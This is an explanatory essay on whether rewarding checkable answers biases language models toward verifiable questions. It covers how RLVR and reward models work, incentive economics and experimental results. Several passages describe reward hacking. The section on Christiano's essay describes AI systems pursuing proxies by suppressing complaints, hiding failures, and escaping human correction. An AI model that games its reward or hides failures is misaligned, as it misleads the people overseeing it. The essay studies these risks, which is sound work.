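# Does rewarding verifiable claims bias AI systems toward questions that can be checked?

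## Checkable questions, unresolvable questions and four kinds of bias

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. In early chatbots, the scores came mainly from human preferences. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly used tasks that a program can score, such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. But many of the judgments people want from an AI system can't be checked against a known answer. Nobody can look up the effect of a policy that no government tried, the state of the world in 2126, or whether a benefit was worth what was given up for it. The worry is that training on answers a program can check steers models,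 and perhaps the people who build them, away from such judgments.

### Two questions about unemployment

"Will US unemployment exceed 6% by December 2027?" and "Did the stimulus of 2009 prevent a worse recession?" both concern the American job market, and the same economist might have views on both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly household survey will settle the first question. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported a rate of 4.0% for November 2026. The answer is yes if any monthly figure through December 2027 is above 6%, and no otherwise. By early 2028, forecasters will be able to find out how well they did.

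The stimulus was the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a package of spending and tax cuts worth about $830 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, also had to estimate this law's effects. CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2014) estimated that the law had lowered the unemployment rate at the end of 2010 by between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points. The range was this wide even though the actual unemployment rate for those months had been public for three years. More data would hardly have helped, because isolating the law's effect requires knowing what the economy would have done without it, and, as CBO put it, "that path cannot be observed."

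A question is *checkable* (or verifiable) if someone can compare its answer with an agreed fact, test or answer key soon enough to reward the answerer. It is *unresolvable* if no such comparison is available. *Resolution* is the moment when the outcome is settled and forecasts can be scored. One way to score them is with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

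These definitions depend on circumstances. "Soon enough" is a shorter time for a company that trains a model over a few weeks than for a tournament that can pay its forecasters next year. A checkable question can also become uncheckable. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 closed the Bureau of Labor Statistics for six weeks, and Fortune (2025) quoted the bureau's former commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, explaining that the household survey cannot be run retrospectively. Forecasts of the October 2025 unemployment rate therefore cannot be checked.

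Expert agreement does not resolve a question either. The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets, a University of Chicago center that polls prominent academic economists, asked its panel whether unemployment at the end of 2010 was lower because of the stimulus. Eighty percent agreed. That is good evidence, and a layperson would be sensible to accept it, but it is still a count of opinions. Robert Hall of Stanford commented that all reasonable models imply this but that "there's enough the models are missing." If the panel shares a mistake of that sort, it will not show up in any later statistic.

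### Why some questions have no check

Some questions will be resolved too late for today's forecasters to be rewarded. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a paper on forecasting such questions, gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. There will be an answer, and people in the 2120s may be able to look it up, but today's forecasters will not be alive to receive a reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of ways to pay for information that nobody can verify, describes a similar problem with predicting a global catastrophe. The catastrophe may come soon, but an expert has little interest in a reward that arrives after it.

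Other questions, like the stimulus question, are counterfactual. They concern what would have happened under conditions that never held. Two checkable questions may not be able to replace a counterfactual one. For example, a forecaster could predict the number of COVID-19 deaths if the government mandates masks and the number if it does not, but Karger and colleagues warn against reading the difference as the effect of the mandate. The forecaster may think a mandate is most likely when many people are dying, and so predict more deaths with the mandate despite being convinced that it would save lives. Also, only one of the two conditions will occur, so the question about the other never resolves.

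A question may also be too vague to check. "Will AI transform office work?" can't be checked because people disagree about what counts as a transformation. Forecasting platforms deal with this by writing resolution criteria. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, the model that vets a candidate question receives the criteria along with the title and some background. A criterion such as "office employment falls by a fifth before 2030" makes the question checkable but also changes it, since office work could change completely without anyone losing a job.

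Other questions would take too much money and time to settle. For example, another laboratory could repeat a published experiment to find out whether it gives the same result, but no laboratory will do this for most papers.

Finally, some questions are evaluative, such as whether it was right to add to the national debt to save jobs in 2009. Two people could agree on every number in the CBO's report and still answer differently.

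Distant questions and those that take many resources to check have true answers, even if nobody sees them. Most economists think counterfactual questions have true answers too (the CBO's range is an estimate of one), although philosophers dispute whether there is always a fact about what would have happened. A vague question has no single answer until someone specifies what it means. Ethicists have long disputed whether evaluative questions have true answers, and measurement won't settle this. When a true answer exists but is hidden, someone designing a scheme to reward honest answers can test it on similar questions that do resolve and see whether it favors accurate people. It is much less clear what such a test would compare for questions of value.

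Real questions often face several of these obstacles at once. The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets also asked its economists whether the benefits of the stimulus would exceed its costs, counting future taxes and any other likely future effects. Agreement dropped to 46%, and 27% were uncertain. José Scheinkman wrote that the answer would depend on future tax and spending policies. Cecilia Rouse was unsure how to interpret one of the phrases, and Austan Goolsbee thought it all depended on how much one values avoiding a short-run collapse. Nancy Stokey objected to the whole exercise, writing, "How can anyone imagine this question is answerable."

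### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program or answer key to determine whether an answer earns reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published recipe for training language models.

A training prompt might read, "A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. How many minutes does the journey take?" The trainers already have the answer, 155. The model writes eight answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Each answer works through the problem and ends with a number in a fixed place. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a box around the final answer as an example. A program extracts each number and compares it with 155. If two match, those two answers receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive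 0.

The trainers then use these rewards to update the model. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the rest of its group, as *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes. The average reward here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words of the two correct answers slightly more probable and the words of the other six slightly less. If all eight answers had been right, or all eight wrong, each would have matched the average and the comparison would not have changed the model. The trainers repeat this process over thousands of prompts.

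*Tulu 3* used a different update rule on the same principle. Its training maximizes the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL

where v is 10 if the answer y to the prompt x is correct and 0 if it is not. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that drift counts against it.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) shows that when the reward is 1 or 0, and the drift penalty is left aside, the only goal is to raise the probability that an answer passes the check. A solution in which two errors cancel out gets the same 1 as a sound one, because the program compares only the final number.

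The stimulus question cannot be used in this loop as it stands, because the program has nothing to compare an answer with. A trainer could write "yes" in the answer key based on the economists' 80%. The loop would then run, and it would reward answers that agree with the economists.

### Reward models

The older source of scores is a *reward model*, a second model trained on human preferences that scores a whole answer without an answer key. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how developers build one. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. In one pair from their survey the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model had answered Jacob Zuma; another had answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources, and the human rater preferred that one. From many such choices the reward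 model learns to give every answer a number r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time.

A reward model can score anything, including an essay on the stimulus. But it estimates which answer people would pick, and people can prefer a wrong answer. No score on its scale means "true", because adding 5 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged.

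Training makes the errors matter more because it pushes the language model toward whatever the reward model overrates, often toward answers unlike any that the raters saw. Liu and colleagues list the typical results as repetitive, overly verbose or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people judge poorly. This is called *reward hacking*, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives it as the reason for keeping learned reward models out of its training on reasoning tasks. Programs that check answers also have exploitable flaws (a test suite can miss a bug), but a fixed rule usually has fewer. Developers also use rubric rewards, in which a model marks an answer against a written list of criteria.

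### Four meanings of "bias toward the checkable"

People who say that rewarding verifiable claims biases AI systems toward checkable questions may be referring to a model's skills, its answers, its choices, or its developers' choices. Any of these biases can occur without the others. For example, a company might train a model only on math and find that it gets better at policy analysis too, an effect known as *transfer*. A model might also be good at policy analysis but still avoid the hard questions.

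The claim about skills is that training on checkable tasks improves performance on those tasks while other abilities stay the same or decline. To test this, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training, ideally along with a copy that received an equal amount of other training. *Tulu 3* reports scores before and after RLVR. In its smaller model, scores rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on grade-school math, fell from 56.1 to 55.0 on a test of resisting common misconceptions, and rose from 33.5 to 34.5 on open-ended chat. Changes of about a point in opposite directions settle very little, and none of these tests consists of unresolvable questions. A proper test would have experts grade answers to such questions without knowing which model wrote them, though the grades would still be opinions. It would also have to distinguish an ability that got worse from one that improved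 more slowly than math.

A separate issue is how a model responds to an unresolvable question. It might give one confident number where the honest answer is a wide range. It might abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the answer is not known or not knowable. Or it might answer an easier, related question. For example, a model asked how the stimulus affected employment might instead give the number of jobs the money paid for, which recipient organizations had to report and which averaged about 76,000 in 2013. That figure is on record, but CBO warns that it does not measure the law's effect on employment, which could be larger or smaller. To test for these responses, researchers could give a model matched pairs of questions, one checkable and one not, before and after training. Graders would count how often it abstains, substitutes a question or states a range. They should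 not automatically treat abstaining as the right answer, since CBO gave a useful range even though it could not observe what would have happened without the law.

A model can show bias in what it chooses to cover only when it has a choice, as when a user asks for a report on the stimulus without specifying the contents. The model may fill the report with payroll figures and leave out whether the debt was worth it. To show a bias, researchers would compare the claims or questions a model selects with those that experts consider most important, and check whether the gap widens as training on checkable rewards continues. The comparison with experts is essential because a preference for claims that readers can verify is often good.

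Developers may favor checkable tasks when they choose what to train on and measure, even if the model itself has no bias. *Tulu 3* drew its roughly 30,000 RLVR prompts from mathematics and from instructions with exact constraints, where verification was relatively straightforward, and left more complex checkers to future work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, advises readers to make a task verifiable if they can, and adds that most of its own tasks "were chosen, in part, because they could be." The habit predates language models. Karger and colleagues say forecasting tournaments neglect policy evaluation partly because questions about a policy's effects can rarely be resolved. A list of training tasks does not prove bias on its own, since developers may also value skill in mathematics and programming for its own sake. One would have to compare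 the list with what users ask for, or see whether the mix of tasks changes when answers become easier to check.

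## Why paying for measurable work can draw effort from the rest

Economists studied this problem in people long before it came up in AI. A common example is a school that ties teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a mathematical model to show when the opponents' concern is justified.

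### A teacher with two tasks

In the model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them, often with errors. The employer offers a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker then decides how much effort to put into each task.

A simple version has a teacher who spends effort t1 on skills that the test covers and t2 on skills that it doesn't. The school pays a bonus of b for each unit of t1. It can't pay for t2, but the teacher cares about those skills anyway, and m stands for how much. (Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus.) The teacher chooses t1 and t2 to maximize

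b·t1 + m·t2 − ½t1² − ½t2² − γ·t1·t2

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the last. The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. If γ is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both must fit into the same lesson. If γ is negative, work on one makes the other easier. For example, it may be easier to teach essay writing to students who already know grammar.

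At the teacher's best choice, the last unit of effort on each task brings in exactly as much as it costs:

b = t1 + γ·t2

m = t2 + γ·t1

Solving these two equations gives

t1 = (b − γm) / (1 − γ²)

t2 = (m − γb) / (1 − γ²)

The bonus affects untested teaching only through the term −γb. A higher bonus therefore reduces t2 if γ is positive and increases it if γ is negative. With m = 1, the numbers are:

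| γ | Bonus b | Tested effort t1 | Untested effort t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When γ is 0.5, raising the bonus by half cuts untested effort by half, and a bonus of 2 would eliminate it. The teacher cares about curiosity as much as before, but now gives up more bonus for time spent on it. Total effort still rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so supporters are right that teachers will work harder. When γ is −0.5, the same raise increases effort on both kinds of teaching.

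The school can protect untested teaching only by changing the bonus. Suppose a unit of tested teaching is worth B1 to the school and a unit of untested teaching B2. For this simple version, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

b = (B1 − γ·B2) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − γ²))

where r is how much the teacher dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the errors in the test scores. If the test has no errors, B1 is 2 and B2 is 1, the best bonus is 1.5 when γ is 0.5. The school pays less than tested teaching is worth so as not to lose too much of the rest. When γ is −0.5 the best bonus is 2.5, because tested teaching now brings some untested teaching with it.

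In some cases the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can easily see whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is paying attention to detail, and without that attention the job is worthless. If the contractor finds both kinds of work equally tiring per hour, even a small bonus for speed will lead them to put all their effort into speed. A fixed wage works better because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and to divide it however the homeowner likes.

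Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can benefit from splitting a job, giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the remaining tasks to another. They cite some evidence that real contracts follow this logic. In the electronic components industry, firms used their own sales staff rather than independent representatives mostly where individual sales were hard to measure. This evidence about which contracts firms choose fits the model, but the comparison didn't measure how much work a bonus had displaced.

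### What carries over to training a language model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward for a correct answer takes the place of the bonus, and γ corresponds to the effect of training in one area on ability in another. A positive γ is like interference, where practice at math makes a model worse at policy analysis, and a negative γ is like transfer, where that practice makes it better.

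A single small training step shows where the effect comes from. Let g1 be the direction in which to change the model's internal numbers so that its score on checkable tasks rises fastest, and g2 the same for open-ended tasks. A step of size η along g1 changes the open-ended score by about

η · (g1 · g2)

If the two directions partly agree, the product in brackets is positive and training on checkable tasks will help open-ended work. The product is negative if they partly conflict, and the training will then harm that work.

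A teacher has limited hours and gets tired, which is a good reason to expect γ to be positive. But a language model has no stock of effort to divide up during gradient descent, the procedure that makes these small changes. Improving at math doesn't use up anything that would otherwise have gone to policy analysis. The economic model therefore gives no reason to expect interference rather than transfer for language models, and only experiments can show which occurs. The effect may also change during training, whereas γ stays fixed.

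This training also has no automatic counterpart to m. The teacher still cares about curiosity however large the bonus is, but a language model gets no reward for its open-ended skills during this training unless the trainers add one. The closest thing in the *Tulu 3* recipe is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which helps preserve whatever abilities the model already had, good or bad. Trainers can also mix in open-ended tasks and score them with a reward model.

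The comparison with the teacher works best within a single answer, where checkable and uncheckable claims compete for space. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word report on the 2009 stimulus, and the grader rewards only claims it can check. Every sentence about whether the extra debt was worthwhile takes up space that could have gone to a payroll figure, so we should expect the model to write fewer such sentences.

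### Where developers put their effort

Developers, unlike their AI models, have limited time and money. An engineer who spends a month writing tests for code cannot spend that month recruiting historians to grade essays. The economic model predicts that a company that judges its progress mainly by checkable benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) will neglect other work unless it has a separate motive to do it. Customers who pay for good advice may provide that motive.

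In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a reason why checkable tasks attract so much of this effort. He notes that some solutions are far easier to check than to find. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Other solutions are easy to propose but hard to check. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it is good for people. Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task.

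Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A system can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions to the same problem, beyond marking them right or wrong.

These properties let a model take many training steps and learn a lot from each. They require more than checkability. For example, the question about US unemployment in 2027 is checkable, but nobody can check an answer within seconds.

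As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence. If researchers rarely build benchmarks for tasks that are hard to check, solved benchmarks can't show how quickly AI has improved at those tasks. The record would look much the same if AI had improved at everything. His other example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. It shows how much a system can achieve with a good check, but not whether other abilities lag behind.

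How easy a task is to verify also depends partly on the developers. Wei notes that checking is quick once people have prepared an answer key or a set of tests. A developer can pay for that preparation on a difficult task, but it is usually cheaper to choose a task for which someone has already done it.

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with earlier computers. He argues that in the 1980s, the best way to predict which jobs computers would change was to ask whether someone could specify the rules, as they could for typing and bookkeeping. For AI, he thinks the better question is whether a system can practice the task by making many quick attempts and automatically receiving a reward for the good ones. For tasks that don't allow this, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned on other tasks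 will carry over. Karpathy thinks this explains why AI has improved quickly at math and code but lagged in creative and strategic work.

In another remark, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Karpathy contrasts ChatGPT's free voice mode, which gets silly questions wrong, with OpenAI's best coding model, which can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. He gives verifiable rewards as one of two reasons for the coding model's progress. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those rewards, though, because the voice mode used a much older model.

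Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes maximizing the time people spend watching videos. A program can measure that time exactly, but the total doesn't show whether the videos were worth watching. A reward can be easy to verify without depending on whether an answer is true.

Luv Verma's book *What Broke & Why* is a small-scale example of how developers select tasks that can be checked. Verma trained models on one or a few graphics processors, using tasks such as grade-school math and fixing software bugs, and chose most of the tasks partly because they were verifiable. On that budget, a check that costs almost nothing to run is attractive. Choosing checkable tasks doesn't imply that others matter less, but practical knowledge then builds up around the checkable ones, which makes them even easier for the next developer. Verma also found that a numerical reward can be misleading, and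 describes one that rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

### Christiano's argument about easily measured goals

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, extends the worry from AI companies to society as a whole. It describes two ways AI could go badly wrong. In the first, "You get what you measure," the trouble comes from the goals that institutions give AI systems, so it could happen even if the systems were good at unresolvable questions. Christiano argues from examples rather than data, so his case depends on how plausible each step is.

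**Easily measured goals are easier to pursue.** In Christiano's example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but can't use trial and error to help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Reducing reported crime is also easier than preventing crime. Few people dispute this step, and the teacher's bonus is another example of it.

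**Machine learning will widen the gap.** AI systems can try far more strategies than people can, and this helps most where success can be measured. Wei and Karpathy give reasons to believe this. One objection is that a system able to hide crime from journalists, surveys and voters would need a broad understanding of people and institutions, and with that understanding it could probably also follow a vague instruction such as "reduce crime, and don't just hide it."

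In the comments on his essay, Christiano accepted that developers could probably prevent crude failures, for example by training a system to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He worries about situations where the videos look fine and the problem lies in facts too complicated for the raters to understand. A system may understand what people meant and still do whatever gets good ratings, if its training rewarded good ratings. This seems a good answer to the objection, though it leaves open how often such situations will arise.

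**Institutions will rely on proxies.** A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Companies already use profit as a measure of value to customers. Christiano expects police forces to use AI to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer. Eventually, he expects, they will do this by suppressing complaints and hiding failures.

People have often noticed when a proxy goes wrong. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to calculate his ideal diet, and the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, tried several more times and settled for a common-sense diet. Dantzig could catch these mistakes because he saw the menu before he ate anything. Mistakes are harder to catch when an AI system acts without waiting for approval, or when the people who would complain can't see the harm.

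Christiano thinks people will fix bad proxies for a while, but that this will become too difficult as the economy gets more complicated. He expects the fixing itself to depend on trial and error by AI systems, with people judging the results by another easy measure. He also expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily.

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this conflicts with the large literature on employers and their agents, which doesn't find that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the employers' losses are modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would be worse off with more capable ones.

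The teacher example suggests why those losses stay modest, and when they might not. The school knows what untested teaching is worth and how the two tasks interact, so it can lower the bonus. It couldn't do this if it couldn't tell that untested teaching had stopped, and it wouldn't dare to if rival schools kept their bonuses and attracted all the students. Christiano later replied to Hanson that he expects losses of the ordinary kind, and that people would probably be richer in absolute terms unless they came into conflict with AI systems. He worries that people would have a smaller share of influence over the future. This makes the scenario more plausible but less obviously a catastrophe.

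Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, considers the claim that people won't be able to regain control the least clear part of Christiano's essay, since Christiano doesn't fully explain why they wouldn't reverse course in time. Clarke suggests five ways they might get stuck. One is a collective action problem, in which each institution is under pressure to use AI with a bad proxy even though everyone would be better off if none did.

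Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, argued in the comments that a halfway state would be unstable. People with fairly trustworthy AI systems would use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period he had described could be brief. He also wrote that, in his median outcome, people would solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

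## What training on checkable answers does to open-ended ability

It is hard to test fairly whether practice at math helps or harms a language model's open-ended work. Suppose a company trains one copy of a model on math problems with an answer key and another on chat requests scored by a reward model. If the second copy is better at chat, the reason could be that it practiced on chat requests, or that the reward model rewards what makes a good reply. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated these two explanations by varying the prompts and the reward independently and keeping the rest of the training the same.

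### Varying the prompts and the reward

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Each training run used 5,000 prompts from one of three sources, or from a mixture of two. The math prompts were competition problems. The web prompts were questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering, each with a reference answer. The chat prompts, such as requests for help with a school science project or for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, had no reference answers.

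A verifier scored only the final answer. It was a program for math and, for the web questions, a small model that compared the answer with the reference. The alternative was a reward model, which didn't need reference answers and so could score responses to all three kinds of prompt. Every run used the same algorithm and made 15 passes through its prompts, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

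Yin and colleagues then tested each model on nine benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems, HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and AlpacaEval 2 has 805 open-ended instructions. For AlpacaEval 2, a separate language model judges each response against one by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard works similarly, but it has 500 prompts and compares responses with those of an older version of GPT-4.

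| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

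Training on math with a verifier made the model much better at chat, raising its AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. In the terms of the teacher example, γ was negative. But training on chat with the reward model raised the score to 61.2, so math training improved the model's chat score to only about half of what chat training achieved.

Although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics, the model trained on chat requests scored 79.2 on MATH500, almost the same as the model trained on math. Its reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0%, while formatting errors were rare from the start, so it wasn't just learning to format its answers correctly. The math-trained model kept a small lead on the hardest competition problems. It solved 14.3% of problems on recent American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) papers, compared with 11.7% for the chat-trained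 model.

Changing the reward mattered most when the prompts left room for different kinds of answers. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval when training on the web questions, but only 4.4 when training on the math problems, presumably because a good math solution needs little besides being correct. More checkable data didn't help with chat. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, no better than the model trained on 5,000 math problems.

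Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs on a model twice the size and found the same pattern. Training on math with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 35.6, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 63.6.

### Why math practice improved chat

A model that has only learned to predict text is bad at conversation for simple reasons, such as failing to end its answers. On Arena-Hard, about a quarter of the starting model's responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after math training. The improvement in chat from math training also came early. The math-trained model's AlpacaEval score was 27.2 after five passes through the prompts and 29.9 after fifteen, while the chat-trained model's score rose from 42.4 to 61.2. Much of what the model learned from math practice seems to have been how to give a complete and orderly answer, which helps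 with almost any request but only needs to be learned once.

If this is right, a model that already knows how to behave as an assistant should gain much less. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to follow instructions. Math training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on the web questions lowered its Arena-Hard score by a point. Chat training with the reward model raised its AlpacaEval score to 35.1 and its Arena-Hard score to 45.9. So checkable training didn't help this model much in conversation or do it any real harm, which fits the change of about one point on open-ended chat in the *Tulu 3* report. The evidence against harm is weak, though, because the training didn't improve Llama's math much either, raising its MATH500 score from 43.6 to 46.8.

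The large losses in the study came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples instead of earning rewards for its own attempts. After imitating 5,000 worked math solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored lower on MATH500 than before (65.8), and its score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, fell from 43.4 to 10.1. Guessing among four options would give about 25, so the model must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Imitating 5,000 chat conversations hurt math more, with a MATH500 score of 46.2, and halved the Arena-Hard score to 12.6. Someone who finds that a math-tuned model is worse at conversation than its predecessor should therefore check how the developers tuned it before blaming rewards for checkable answers.

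In the reinforcement learning runs on this model that made all 15 passes in a single stage, the only scores that ended lower than they started were on GPQA, even though it is a checkable test. The GPQA score fell from 43.4 to 38.9 after training on the web questions with a verifier, and to 41.9 and 42.9 after chat training with two smaller reward models. These drops may well be chance, because GPQA has only 198 questions and two runs of another configuration that differed only in their random seed scored 4 points apart on it.

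### Combining the two kinds of training

Companies usually train on both kinds of task. Yin and colleagues tried this by making half of the 5,000 prompts math and half chat, with the reward model scoring everything. The resulting model scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. Under the same reward model, the AlpacaEval score was 34.3 with no chat prompts and 61.2 with only chat prompts. Trainers have a limited number of training steps, and when the number of prompts is fixed, each math problem takes the place of a chat request. This tradeoff exists even if the model itself has no limited supply of effort to divide between tasks.

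Yin and colleagues then kept the same prompts but used the verifier to score the math half. The MATH500 score rose to 81.0 and AlpacaEval fell to 46.5, while Arena-Hard stayed about the same. When they repeated the run that used only the reward model, it scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 52.5 on AlpacaEval. The verifier's advantage in math could therefore easily be luck, but its disadvantage on AlpacaEval is harder to attribute to luck. The verifier may not be the only cause of that disadvantage, because they also divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two kinds of reward to a similar scale, which could have changed how much the chat half influenced the model.

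The two-stage runs come closest to showing a real loss. In these, the model completed a full run of each kind of training, one after the other, for twice the total. When math with a verifier followed chat with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2 to 52.2. But Arena-Hard rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2, and when web questions replaced math in the second stage, the AlpacaEval score was 60.4. If checkable training had damaged conversation in general, both scores should have fallen.

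Putting the math stage first gave the 4B model its best MATH500 score of any run, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3. Its AlpacaEval score was only 48.8, compared with 61.2 after the same chat stage alone. Adding a stage of math with a verifier therefore lowered the AlpacaEval score whether it came before or after the chat stage, but did not lower the Arena-Hard score. Each configuration was run only once and the two tests gave different results, so this is more a reason to look for losses in larger experiments than a demonstration of one.

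### What a win rate leaves out

All these chat scores come from another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which picked the better of two responses without reference answers for the open-ended requests. Length and formatting can bias such judgments, and the chat-trained model wrote longer responses, typically 729 tokens (words or pieces of words) on AlpacaEval compared with about 440 for the models trained with verifiers. Yin and colleagues also computed Arena-Hard scores that statistically adjust for length and formatting, and the chat-trained model still scored higher, 77.0 to 62.8.

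A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also scored three of the trained models. It ranked them in the same order but gave much lower scores. The chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the math-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9, which narrowed the gap between them from 31 points to 13. Gemini did not score the starting model, so the finding that math training improved chat depends on the first judge, but the improvement was large enough that another judge would probably have found it too.

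The comparison is also a little unfair. A reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and a judge in a chat benchmark estimates much the same thing. The chat-trained model was in effect trained for a test like the one it took, just as the math-trained model was trained on problems from the same collection as MATH500. Some of the chat-trained model's lead could be skill at producing responses that judges prefer.

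When a question can't be resolved, a judge may prefer an answer that is less sound. Suppose one model states that the stimulus lowered unemployment by 1.1 percentage points at the end of 2010, and another gives the CBO's range and explains why nobody can narrow it much. A judge could easily prefer the first answer because it is crisper. A different judge might reward any answer that sounds cautious, including one that withholds a useful estimate. In either case, the win rate would not measure how well the model had weighed the evidence. Few of the requests in this kind of training require such weighing. The largest category of chat prompts was technology and computing, at 24%, followed by arts and entertainment, and then by lifestyle, food and travel.

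The models were also small, and they answered in a single turn without the long reasoning that current systems often do first. The study doesn't show whether a model that reasons at length would apply more of what it learned from mathematics to an argument about policy, or would apply habits that don't suit that kind of argument.

### Giving open-ended tasks an answer key

Rewards of 1 and 0 can work for open-ended tasks, despite the low chat scores under a verifier, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025). They took about 20,000 requests from datasets that record which of two responses was preferred. They showed a model each request with both responses, in random order, and asked it to pick the better one. A program could then check the choice against the record.

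When the model trained only on multiple-choice questions, it had no need to write more than a letter, and its responses became very short. They stayed that way until Zhang and colleagues added some ordinary training with a reward model, which had a weight of 0.1 and used 5% of the prompts in one of their datasets. In this case, checkable rewards narrowed what the model did, and a small amount of additional training corrected the problem.

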